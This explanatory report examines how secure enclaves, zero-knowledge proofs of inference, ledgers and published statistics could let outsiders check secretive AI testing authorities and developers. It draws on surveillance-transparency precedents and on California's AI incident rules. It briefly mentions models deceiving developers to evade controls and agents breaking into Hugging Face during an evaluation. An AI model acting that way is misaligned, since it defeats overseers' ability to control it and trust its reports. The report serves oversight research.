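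Some gaps remained besides Google's role in checking the attestation. The plan let each side black out parts of its code, provided the software confirmed that the hidden parts used only approved functions, none of which could send data out. Rewriting Gemini's code to fit this rule would have taken a big engineering effort, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google had inspected. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file. The machine was in Google's cloud, protected by the Intel and Nvidia technology that the physical attacks target. Nothing suggests that Google tried to read the prompts, but AVERI trusted Google more than the phrase "double-blind" implies.

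*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy just as companies do, because otherwise it is hard to trust the evaluators' independence or results. A developer that can see an evaluator's questions can guess what the evaluator suspects.

### Attestable audits and what they cost

In all these pilots, participants learned more than the public did. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea so that a model's users can also check the result.

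The auditor loads a test and the developer loads a model, both encrypted, into an enclave. The enclave runs the test and produces a single score. It then signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test questions and the testing code, and publishes the statement in a public log. Later, when someone queries the model, a second enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. The answer comes with an attestation that the audited model produced it. This lets users detect when a company has one model audited and sells another, as long as the company serves the model from an enclave.

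They built a prototype with Llama 3.1, a fairly small open model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave's limited memory forced them to compress the model, and they had to run it on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor.

| Set-up | Speed (tokens per second) | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
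| Same processing power, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, full model, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Giving up the graphics processor made the audit nearly 22 times as expensive, at $2.61 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Using the enclave roughly doubled that to $5.80, about 48 times the cost on the graphics processor. A test that needed five million tokens would cost $290 and take a month in the enclave, compared with $6 and seven hours on the graphics processor. An oversight body could easily afford the $290, but the month would be a problem if it had only 30 days with a model.

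Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version using graphics processors with enclaves would cut the overhead to about five times. The Gemini paper puts it at under 5%, but takes that figure from a 2023 Nvidia article instead of measuring it in the pilot. The overhead for a very large model is uncertain, because such a model needs many processors working together and the 2026 pilot used only one. According to both OpenMined reports, computing is no longer the main bottleneck, and legal agreements and code review now take more of the time.

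The prototype's users have to trust Amazon, which made the enclave. An auditor could rely less on any one maker by repeating the audit on chips from several, since a forger would then have to break all of them to fake matching results. But each extra machine would hold another copy of the secrets, and a thief would have to break only one. Given the attacks of 2025, repeating the audit looks sensible for test questions that will soon be retired, but unwise for questions about biological weapons.

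### An outside test of the hidden benchmark

These projects mostly use enclaves to test a company's model. An outsider could use the same tools to test the overseer.

The example authority says that its secret benchmark measures hacking skill. Suppose a university has five models whose hacking skill it has already measured in its own way, and wants to know whether the benchmark puts them in the same order. It could find out without seeing a question:

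1. The university logs a commitment to the five models and the order it expects.
2. The authority provides mock questions in the benchmark's format. The university writes the test code, and both sides read and approve it.
3. The national audit office starts an enclave on a machine in its own building, and both sides check the attestation.
4. The authority uploads the benchmark and its salt. The code stops unless they match the commitment that the authority logged before testing began, so the authority can't substitute a better benchmark.
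5. The university uploads its models, which the code checks in the same way.
6. The code runs the test and releases one signed answer, "match" or "no match", which goes into the log. The enclave deletes everything else.

A benchmark that measured nothing would put five models in the right order only one time in 120. A yes-or-no answer also reveals at most one bit of information about the questions, while five exact scores from 0 to 100 could reveal about 33 bits. The authority would still have to limit the number of runs, because a university that could repeat the test hundreds of times with specially built models could gradually work out what the benchmark contains.

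The test doesn't show that the authority used this benchmark on the 40 models it reported on. To show that, the authority would have to run its own tests in an enclave, as in an attestable audit, so that every logged score came with the hashes of the model and the benchmark. An outsider could then confirm that all 40 models were given the same questions, which is the first part of the authority's claim to favour no developer. This works for automated questions, but it wouldn't cover the hours that testers spend attacking safeguards by hand, which is where the example authority went wrong.

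### Who chooses the questions

The authority could refuse to approve the university's code. Beers and Toner note that in every use of OpenMined's system so far, the model's owner could reject any question, and they suggest that legislation could require owners to accept important research. They also argue that since the technology exists, owners can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse. That is reasonable for data like Dailymotion's. But they wrote before TEE.fail, which gives a body guarding dangerous test questions a better reason to hesitate, at least until it can control physical access to the machine.

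A cleverer authority would approve easy questions. Suppose that repeated runs of the same model have a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the audit example. If the university's models average 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, the benchmark will almost always rank them correctly. But the authority's decisions depend on whether a model is above or below 60, and the benchmark would rank two models that average 59 and 61 in the wrong order about a third of the time. The authority could approve the test with widely spaced scores, reject the one with close scores, and truthfully announce that outsiders had validated its benchmark.

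The university might not realise it had asked the wrong question, because the threshold is secret. The authority's cleared panel knows the threshold, so it could choose models that score near it and give them to the university without explaining why. Or the code could take the threshold as another secret input and report only how often repeated runs put the same model on different sides of it.

Whoever sets the privacy budget has a similar power. In the Christchurch pilot, the company that owned the data set the budget. If the authority set a small budget and let a friendly study use it up in January, it could reject a critical study in March on apparently technical grounds. The committee that approves research projects should therefore also set the budget, and reserve part of it for questions the authority doesn't want asked.

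The panel still has to handle questions that can't be answered by running code, such as why a tester stopped after ten hours. For the other questions, the committee's published list of applications should describe each proposed test in enough detail for another expert to see how hard the approved tests were.

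## Proving a statement about secret records

The example authority holds every score and the danger threshold, so it can work out without joint computation that six of its 40 models exceeded the threshold. To convince outsiders who have neither the scores nor the threshold, it can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

### A proof by shuffling

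Suppose the authority has logged a commitment to one mark for each model, 1 if the model exceeded the threshold and 0 if it didn't. It uses Pedersen commitments, which have a convenient property. The authority can make a second commitment to the same mark with a different salt, and show that the two match by disclosing only the difference between the salts. It then goes through these steps with a sceptical journalist:

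1. The authority makes a fresh commitment to each of the 40 marks, shuffles them and hands them over.
2. The journalist tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the authority opens all 40 new commitments and the journalist counts the 1s.
4. On tails, the authority discloses the order of the shuffle and the differences between the salts. The journalist confirms that the new commitments contain the same marks as the logged ones.

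If the true number is seven, an honest shuffle fails on heads and a doctored one fails on tails, so the journalist has a 50% chance of catching the lie in each round. After 20 rounds, a lying authority has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going undetected.

The journalist learns only the total. On heads she sees six 1s in a random order, and on tails she sees the order but no marks. She could have made up the whole exchange herself if she had known how each coin would land, so she can't have learned anything else from it. Cryptographers define zero knowledge in roughly this way.

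Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, set out the properties that such a proof needs when an auditor uses it to examine an AI model:

- Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement can convince an honest checker.
- Soundness means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of passing off a false statement.
- Zero knowledge means that the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true.
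- Succinctness means that the proof's size and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the computation behind it.

The shuffling proof convinces only the journalist, since anyone else might suspect her of agreeing the coin tosses with the authority in advance. To make a proof that anyone can check later, the authority replaces the coin with a hash of its own shuffled commitments, which it can't predict or control. It could still try millions of shuffles in private until it got lucky, so 20 rounds would no longer be enough, but with 128 no computer would have a realistic chance of cheating.

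### Six of 40

The shuffling proof assumes the marks are correct. The authority must also prove that the marks match the scores and threshold in its log, so it writes the full statement as a set of conditions on secret numbers. Here *s* is a model's score, *b* is its mark and *t* is the threshold.

1. Each score, hashed with its salt, gives the commitment in the log, and so does the threshold.
2. Each mark is 0 or 1, which is the same as requiring *b*(1 − *b*) = 0.
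3. For each model, *b*(*s* − *t* − 1) + (1 − *b*)(*t* − *s*) is a whole number from 0 to 127.
4. The 40 marks add up to six.

The third condition forces the authority to mark each model correctly. If the threshold is 60 and a model scored 64, a mark of 1 gives 3, which is in range. If the authority changes the mark to 0, the result is −4, which is out of range, so the proof fails.

Modern proof systems check all the conditions at once. Roughly speaking, the software combines the errors in the equations into a single polynomial, which is zero everywhere if every condition holds. If any condition fails, the polynomial is zero at only a few points, so evaluating it at one random point from an extremely large set will almost certainly reveal a false claim. This is why a short proof can cover a long computation. Random numbers mask the values the checker sees.

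An outsider who has checked the proof knows that the log contains commitments to 40 scores and a January threshold, and that exactly six of the scores exceed it. She doesn't know which six, what the threshold is, or whether any other model came close. She also doesn't know whether the tests measured anything real, whether the log is missing a 41st model, or whether the threshold was sensible.

In the batched version of the authority's log, 398 of the 520 yearly entries are supposed to be blank, and the auditor had to open every blank to rule out a spare threshold. The authority could instead prove that all 520 entries are of permitted kinds and that exactly one contains a threshold, without revealing the kind of any entry. The public could check this proof without relying on the auditor.

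### Sealed surveillance orders

The fullest design for using such proofs on a secretive part of government comes from MIT. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) starts from complaints by Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, about court orders that make technology companies hand over users' data.

Courts seal these orders for user data and often forbid the company to tell the user. Judges forget to lift the seals, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. Hardly anyone appeals, because the user doesn't know about the order, the company saves money by cooperating, and an agency that loses would rather not risk a bad precedent. Nobody can measure the total number of orders. Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement in 2016, concerning 57,392 accounts, but the public knows this only because Google chose to publish it.

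Smith had proposed a public cover sheet for each order. The MIT team replaced the sheet of paper with a public append-only ledger, and made different assumptions about each group involved:

| Actor | Assumed behaviour | What it posts |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Follow the procedure, but may pry into other courts' business or forget to unseal orders | A commitment to each order, with the date its seal expires |
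| Law enforcement agencies | May cheat, for example by forging an order | A commitment to each data request, with a proof that it matches an order |
| Companies | May cheat, for example by handing over too much | A commitment to the data supplied, with a proof that the order covers it |
| The public | May include criminals looking for signs of an investigation | Nothing; anyone can read the ledger and check the proofs |

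Forgery was a concern. In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

The team built three kinds of proof. One shows that whoever posted a commitment knows what is in it and could open it. Another shows that two commitments contain the same thing, such as the email address in an agency's request and the one the judge approved. To make this proof, the agency needs the judge's salt, so the judge includes it in the sealed order. But the proof also lets the public see which order the request came from, and a criminal might work out which court was active. The third kind avoids this by showing only that the request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders.

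Each proof was 287 bytes long. Making one on a 16-core computer took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes. Checking took a few milliseconds for the first two kinds and about a third of a second for the third kind with 1,000 orders. The example authority's proof involves 41 hashes instead of two, so it would probably take a minute or two on the same machine.

The software needs a pair of public keys before anyone can make or check a proof. Generating the keys uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several respected institutions, such as the Supreme Court, generate the keys together, because the keys are safe if even one participant is honest. The example authority should not generate its own keys. It could instead use one of the newer systems built only on hash functions, whose setup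 involves no such secret.

### Counting across 900 judges

The design also lets the courts publish statistics, such as how many orders they issued for data from Google or how many courts issued more than ten. The courts calculate these using secure multi-party computation, so no court sees another's figures.

The obvious arrangement, in which every judge's computer exchanges messages with all the others, was too slow. Adding up figures from 300 judges took nearly eight minutes, and there are about 900 federal judges. The time grew with the square of the number of judges, and the calculation would stall if a single judge went offline.

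The team's solution copies the structure of the courts. Each judge splits a figure into 12 secret shares, sends one to each of 12 federal appeals courts, and can then disconnect while the appeals courts' servers do the calculation. The servers added up figures from 1,000 judges in less than 20 seconds, and the figures stay secret as long as at least one of the 12 servers is honest. Counting how many figures exceed a cut-off took tens of minutes for about 250 judges, which is still fast enough for a report published once or twice a year. These tests simulated all the courts on one computer with made-up data, so they show that the calculation is feasible but not how well it would run in real courthouses.

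### What the ledger cannot force

Frankle and colleagues admit that "technological means alone" cannot ensure that the ledger matches events, so they rely partly on the participants watching one another. If an agency asks a company for more than it logged, the company can tell the judge, and an agency can report a company that logs its response wrongly. If the two collude and log nothing, the ledger will have no record of the request. The team says a judge should ask for the ledger entries when the data is presented as evidence in court. But MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* points out that many such cases never lead to charges, so this check may never take place.

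According to MIT News, the team was exploring a prototype with individual federal judges in 2018, and Smith hoped that court administrators would embrace the idea. No court appears to have adopted it.

An AI oversight body would find the design harder to use than a court would. The ledger works because the judges, whom the team trusts to log honestly, post the orders that everyone else's actions are checked against. In AI testing, the body under suspicion both makes the decisions and keeps the evidence. The closest substitute for the judge's order is the developer's own record of what it submitted, but the developer may be glad if a test goes missing.

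### An enforcer in the middle

*SAMPL*, a 2019 paper by Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues, argues that the MIT design expects too much of its participants, because agencies forget to log things and companies may be too afraid of retribution to report an agency. The paper cites a Justice Department finding that company employees had given telephone records to the FBI in response to only verbal and email requests.

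They also complain that the MIT proofs show only that an agency or company knows about a court order, not that it obeyed the order. This is a little unfair, since one of the proofs ties the target of a request to the order. But none of the three proofs the MIT team built shows that a company withheld data the order didn't cover.

SAMPL adds an independent "Enforcer" that every request and delivery of data must pass through, and it forwards only those that comply with the court order. The Enforcer knows the target only by a pseudonym, and it cannot read the emails because the company sends the decryption key directly to the agency. Panwar and colleagues suggest giving the job to a watchdog such as the Justice Department's inspector general, who would stop violations as they happened instead of reporting on them years later.

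For the example authority, the enforcer could be a server at the national audit office that every submission and decision had to pass through. This would make it much harder to leave something out of the log by accident, though it wouldn't stop someone from giving an approval by telephone. Someone would also have to monitor the enforcer.

### Proving obedience to a secret rule

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017), an earlier proposal by two members of the MIT team, covers a more extreme case, where the public can't see the law either. Under its scheme, a government body can prove that a secret record complies with a secret rule. The scheme prevents back-dating, so nobody can write the rule afterwards to fit the record. In one variant, a body that breaks a rule has to pay a fee, and the record of the violation stays private.

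The White House could apply this to its unpublished seven-page framework. It could log a commitment to the text, then prove for each model that officials had kept to the same 30-day limit and consulted everyone on the same list. Developers would at least know that the rules had not changed between models.

However, a computer can only check a rule that someone has turned into equations, which is easy for a time limit but not for an instruction to share results "as appropriate". The public also wouldn't know whether the rule was any good, since the director could prove compliance even with a rule that let him approve any model he liked. Goldwasser and Park open with a passage from Kafka about how painful it is to live under laws one doesn't know, but their proofs would do little to relieve that pain. The proofs seem most useful when a rule has to stay secret for a good reason and some trusted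 forum has already read it.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A developer can use the same mathematics to prove something about a model without showing its weights. The usual commercial reason for wanting such a proof, given by Qu, Sun and colleagues in *zkGPT*, is that a company might save money by secretly serving a smaller model than the one its customers pay for. An overseer would similarly worry that a developer might submit one model for testing and sell another.

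The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each answer, it proves that running those weights on the customer's prompt gives that answer. The proof has to cover the whole computation, so producing it takes a lot of processing and memory. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that AI chips are fast because they work with short, approximate numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic on longer ones. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. Proving a single fine-tuning step for a model with seven billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on one graphics processor only because the software handles one layer at a time.

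In 2025, proving a model's run still looked prohibitively slow. *ZKTorch* (2025) took 599 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, even though it was six times faster than an earlier system. zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Since a model makes one pass for every token it writes, *DiFR* (2025) estimated that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days and called such proofs impractical.

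That verdict was soon out of date, partly because newer systems prove a whole sequence of tokens at once. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve. Solberg (2026), who built a rival system, gives the fullest independent account in *Sable*. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token. It hides the weights and handles about 111 tokens a second on one high-end graphics processor. Proving takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

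By default, though, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the answer. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. Solberg also notes that FlashProve doesn't check the random choices a model makes when generating text, and that an answer someone has cut short still passes as a shorter answer.

Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole answer, including the random choices and the point where the model stops. Proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. At that rate, the five-million-token test described earlier would take about 31 hours and cost $78. It would have taken a month in the enclave prototype, which used a smaller model.

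Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. The five-million-token test would need about 1,200 proofs, or 6% of that number. Each proof is also large (135 megabytes) and takes 19 seconds to check.

Both systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and prove things about the converted version. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same next token as the original only 86% of the time on one standard text. The difference matters less for test scores. Sable's versions of two newer models came within two points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test. But a proof about the converted model doesn't guarantee anything about the original, so the developer would have to sell the version it submitted for testing.

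Some researchers avoid most of the computation by proving less. In the method from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to all the intermediate values but opens only a few. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds on a model with seven billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds to make a full zkLLM proof. But the checker sees some of the weights and has to assume that a different model would be detectable from the opened values.

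### Test scores and training data

An overseer usually wants to know how a model did on a whole test, which requires proving more than a single answer. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes an early system, ezDPS, which proved that a hidden model reached a minimum accuracy on public data. *FairZK* (2025) does something similar for a measure of fairness, although the checker still learns the model's architecture.

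If the test data were public, a developer could train its model on it. Liang and colleagues prevent this by fixing the order of events. The auditor first announces how it will score the model, then the developer commits to the model's weights, and then the auditor discloses the questions. The developer runs the model and proves its score. They estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. They timed the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the results, so a complete proof could take longer.

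With this method, the authority could use its secret questions only once. Whoever makes a zero-knowledge proof has to know all the secrets in it, so the developer would have to see the questions to prove its answers. The authority could keep the questions hidden by making the proof itself, but only if the developer handed over the weights. If neither side will show the other its secrets, they need an enclave. Proofs suit questions that the authority plans to retire after one use better.

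Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder, because training involves many steps and each costs more to prove than an answer. The reported figures come from different machines and settings, so they are only a rough guide:

| System | Parameters | What the prover proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 10 million | One training step | 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit | 3.5 million | One training step on committed data | 328 seconds |
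| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | One fine-tuning step | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |

Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning step it proves. At 249 seconds a step, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days, which a developer might accept for an important model. But this fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to an existing model, so the proof shows nothing about the data used to train the existing model. Liang and colleagues consider proving every step of a large language model's training impractical with current techniques. An overseer who wants to know whether a developer trained a leading model on, say, virology papers will need another method.

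### True proofs about false records

More record-keepers can help with the input problem, which better proofs do not address. Suppose a foreign institute retests ten of the 40 models and logs a commitment to each of its scores before seeing the authority's. The two bodies could then prove, without publishing any score, that each pair of scores differs by no more than eight points, a margin rarely exceeded when tests are run honestly. A tester who wanted to hide a dangerous result would need an accomplice at the institute. The developer can also log the hash of the model it submitted, and the authority can prove that it tested a model with the same hash.

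This works only when the parties have different interests.

### Statements chosen to flatter

The authority could also choose which true statements to prove. It could prove that testers spent at least ten hours attacking the safeguards of every dangerous model, which sounds reassuring. It could not prove that no model got more than twice as much testing time as another, because one developer's models got 40 hours each. Someone has to ask for a proof of the second statement, because otherwise the authority can leave it out.

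The legislature could therefore set a list of statements in January, before anyone knows the results. In December, the authority would have to prove each one or say publicly that it can't, so a missing proof would be as easy to notice as a late report.

The authority would sometimes have a good reason to refuse an extra request. Every statement reveals something, even when its proof reveals nothing more. If critics could ask whether the threshold was above 50, then whether it was above 75, and so on, seven answers would reveal any whole number from 0 to 100. The committee that approves research projects and sets the privacy budget could rule on these requests too.

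### Proofs that few people can read

Most citizens will never check a zero-knowledge proof, and a politician who dislikes the result can call it a trick. Even specialists can miss a mistake. If the authority's programmers left out the condition that each mark must be 0 or 1, the authority could give a mark of −1 to a model that scored 50. The formula in the third condition would give 31, which is in range, so the total would fall from six to five and the proof would still pass every check. Solberg had to guard against a related danger in Sable, whose arithmetic wraps round like a clock's, because a carelessly written equation could hold in that arithmetic but not for real numbers.

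People rely on things they can't check themselves, provided that others with different loyalties can. A newspaper, a university and an opposition party could each run checking software written by a different team, so that a bug or back door in one program would show up as a disagreement. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) offers a small example, with one checking program in Rust and another in Python. On a small demonstration problem, the Rust program rejected all 256 deliberately altered versions of a proof. The developers also used the proof-checking language Lean to confirm that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but they only tested the programs that carry it out, so a programming error could still let a false proof through.

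Separate checking programs don't help if they all check the same faulty conditions. The authority should therefore publish the conditions, with a plain-English version, well before it first uses them, and pay a reward to anyone who finds a way to cheat. Reviewers would need to be good at mathematics but wouldn't need a security clearance, because the conditions contain no secrets.

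## Publishing totals and ranges

Anyone can read a published total, including the many people who could not check a zero-knowledge proof. Intelligence agencies have published totals about their own secret work for more than a decade, and the example authority does the same when it announces that six of its 40 models exceeded the danger threshold. Publishing a total requires deciding what to count, what period to cover, how much detail to give, whether to give the exact figure or a range, how long to wait, and who will vouch for the result.

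### What to count

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The collection includes messages to and from Americans, and the agencies can search it for a particular American. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the spy agencies, publishes yearly figures on these searches.

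The latest edition, ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), explains in detail how agencies count their searches. Suppose analysts run six searches using three email addresses. If they search the contents of messages, the total goes up by three, because the agencies count search terms. If NSA analysts search only the records of who contacted whom, the total goes up by six, because the NSA counts every search of those records. Neither figure is a number of people, since one person can have a passport number and several email addresses. The NSA's total for content searches also includes terms that its lawyers approved but nobody used.

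The FBI changed its unit. It first published a count of every search, then switched to counting each search term once, however often staff used it. To its credit, ODNI gave the figures for three years both ways in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* for 2022. Adding the later figures gives this table:

| Twelve months to November | Every search | Each term counted once |
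|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,324,057 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 |
| 2025 | – | 7,413 |

The new method cut the 2022 figure by 42% without any change in what FBI staff had done. Comparing the old figure for 2022 with the new one for 2023 shows a fall of 72%, but using the new method for both years shows a fall of 52%. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, written by critics of the searches, makes roughly the first comparison, though it does mention the new method.

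Much of the decline was real. In 2021 the FBI changed its systems so that staff had to choose to search the Section 702 collection, which they had previously searched by default. But the peak that year was also unusual, because about 1.9 million of the searches came from a single investigation into foreign hackers, in which the FBI looked for possible victims. The FBI also runs searches in batches, and if one search in a batch of 50 concerns an American, it counts all 50 as searches about Americans.

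These quirks at least appear in the published notes. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a bigger problem. FBI staff had a filter for finding people who had been in contact with a foreign target and reading their messages. The FBI hadn't treated this as searching, so nobody had counted it. According to Just Security, the FBI didn't disable the filter until early 2025, so the totals for 2024 and 2025 are too low by an unknown amount. The Brennan Center, a legal think tank, explains that the public learned of the filter from a March 2025 surveillance court opinion. The American Prospect (2026) reports that a year later the court objected to filter tools again, this time at the NSA as well as the FBI.

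Staff can also put a search in the wrong category. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that government lawyers found 66 searches about Americans among those the FBI had labelled as being about foreigners. These were only 0.6% of the searches the lawyers checked, and one employee using outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of the 66. The inspector general's total of 9,089 searches about Americans in the year to April 2025 differs from both of ODNI's figures because it covers different months and includes duplicates.

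The example authority would have to define what counts as a model. Suppose a developer submits one that scores 64 against the threshold of 60, retrains it, and submits it again with a score of 55. If the authority counts only final versions, it would no longer include this model in the six. Both ways of counting are defensible, but the authority should log its choice in January, before it knows which produces the more comfortable figure. If it later changes the definition, it should publish at least one year's figures both ways, as ODNI did.

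It should also publish its corrections. ODNI reported a combined 9,707 search terms for the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center in 2018. It later raised that figure by 43%, to 13,892, after the NSA found that it had undercounted its share.

### Period and detail

The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November, because the surveillance court asks for quarterly figures on that cycle, while the other agencies use the calendar year. This mismatch is a minor problem compared with choosing a period so short that one event dominates the total. For some statistics, even a year is too short. In 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 identities of American people and companies to other agencies that asked for them, up from 12,873 the year before. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers attacking critical infrastructure.

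Readers also need the figures, not only an official's description of them. ODNI says the FBI's searches "increased slightly" in 2025, but they rose by 34%.

More detail usually makes a total more useful. Since January 2025, the FBI has had to estimate how many of its search terms concern people it is investigating (3,934 in the latest report) and how many it used mainly to protect the person concerned (786). These figures are more useful than the total to a member of Congress deciding what to ask about next. Detail also makes it easier to identify individual cases, which is why research facilities set minimum cell sizes. The authority could safely report that two of its six models were delayed and four were released, but a table by developer would reveal too much.

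### Exact figures or bands

The best-known bands apply to companies. The FBI can demand customer records from a communications company with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval, or obtain an order under the surveillance act, usually from the surveillance court. Until 2014 the number of demands that a company received was classified. After Edward Snowden's leaks the government relented a little, and the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 wrote the compromise into law. A company can choose one of four ways to report:

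| Width of band | How often | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Every six months | Letters and types of order separately, in the most detail |
| 500 | Every six months | Letters and types of order separately, in less detail |
| 250 | Every six months | Everything combined |
| 100 | Once a year | Everything combined |

A company that wants a narrower band therefore has to give up detail, and figures published in the narrowest band must also be at least a year old. The law lets the government and a company agree on another form of publication, as FindLaw's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders* shows, but a company can't insist on one.

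Every band starts at zero, so a company that received 99 demands and a company that received none would both report 0 to 99. The company that received none is not allowed to say so.

Twitter wanted to publish more detail. In April 2014 it sent the FBI a draft report with the exact numbers of letters and orders it had received in six months, and with narrower ranges starting at 1 to 99 and 1 to 24. It also wanted to report "zero" where that was true. The FBI replied that the figures were classified, and Twitter sued. It lost in the federal appeals court for the western states in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023), and in January 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal.

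The judges applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American free speech law, and still ruled for the government. They accepted that exact figures would show foreign adversaries which services the government was watching and which were safer to use. But they said this conclusion depended "principally" on classified evidence. The government had refused to show that evidence to one of Twitter's lawyers, saying he had no need to know it, even though he had passed a background check for a security clearance. Judge VanDyke agreed with the result but thought the unclassified evidence was enough. His approach would have been better for accountability, because outsiders could have judged the whole argument. The digital-rights group EFF called the ruling "disappointing" and "dangerous".

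The argument about adversaries is reasonable for a single company's figures but much weaker for national totals, which don't tell a spy which email service to avoid. The government seems to agree, since ODNI publishes some very small numbers exactly. In 2025 the surveillance court issued three orders on Section 702 programmes, one of them a refusal. The government gave notice in six criminal cases that it meant to use certain surveillance evidence, and the FBI opened no ordinary criminal investigations of Americans based on Section 702 data. But under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, ODNI must report a few other estimates as "fewer than 500" if they fall below that number.

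A published band is informative only if it is narrow compared with the largest possible answer. If the example authority copied the companies' narrowest band, it would report that 0 to 99 models had exceeded the threshold. It tested only 40, so it would publish the same band whether none of them was dangerous or all of them were. A band of 5 to 9 would be more useful because it rules out zero and puts the share of dangerous models between about an eighth and a quarter.

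### Delay and certification

Delay makes a figure less sensitive, since an investigation may be over by the time anyone reads about it. American law requires companies that report in bands of 1,000 or 500 to wait at least 180 days before including surveillance orders. The wait is 540 days if the order is the first for a new service, since a sudden change could otherwise reveal that the government had just gained access to that service. ODNI must publish its own report on the previous year every April.

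In Britain, delay also depends on the prime minister. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the use of surveillance powers by more than 600 public authorities. He sent IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* (2025) to the prime minister on 24 July 2025. Starmer (2025) announced in *Tuesday 16th December 2025* that he had laid it before Parliament that day, almost five months later. Earlier reports took even longer, and the one for 2018 came out in March 2020, according to IPCO's *Annual Reports*. The prime minister can also leave out parts of a report on security grounds, but must tell Parliament when he does.

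Britain has a better way to verify the figures, because the commissioner's inspectors visit the agencies and investigate mistakes themselves. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* says they looked into 11 potentially serious errors that year, and that in two cases the commissioner decided the people affected should be told. One case concerned the seizure of migrants' phones and the other a wrongful arrest. When there are so few cases, readers learn far more from a sentence about each one than from the total.

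American agencies mostly count their own activity, and much of what ODNI publishes is legally a "good faith estimate". Justice Department lawyers review the FBI's searches about Americans, but the inspector general relied on those lawyers' findings instead of rechecking individual searches. For the example authority, the national audit office could certify the total, or the authority could prove that the total matches the log. The certifier should also check the definition of what is counted, because checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal that the authority had counted the wrong thing.

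### The new rules for AI incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The state's attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers at AI companies.

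These summaries will matter because the underlying reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office must leave out of the summaries anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law doesn't prescribe bands or a minimum count, so the office will have to make most of the choices itself.

The definition is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without hurting anyone, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to draw out such behaviour. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so lawyers could argue about whether that incident belongs in the total. The office could therefore report zero incidents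 after a fairly alarming year. A backlog would also lower the figure, because the office counts only incidents it has reviewed.

Anonymity will be hard to preserve because so few companies train models of this size. If the summary mentions one model theft and a developer has already told the press about a theft, readers will know which developer it was even without the name.

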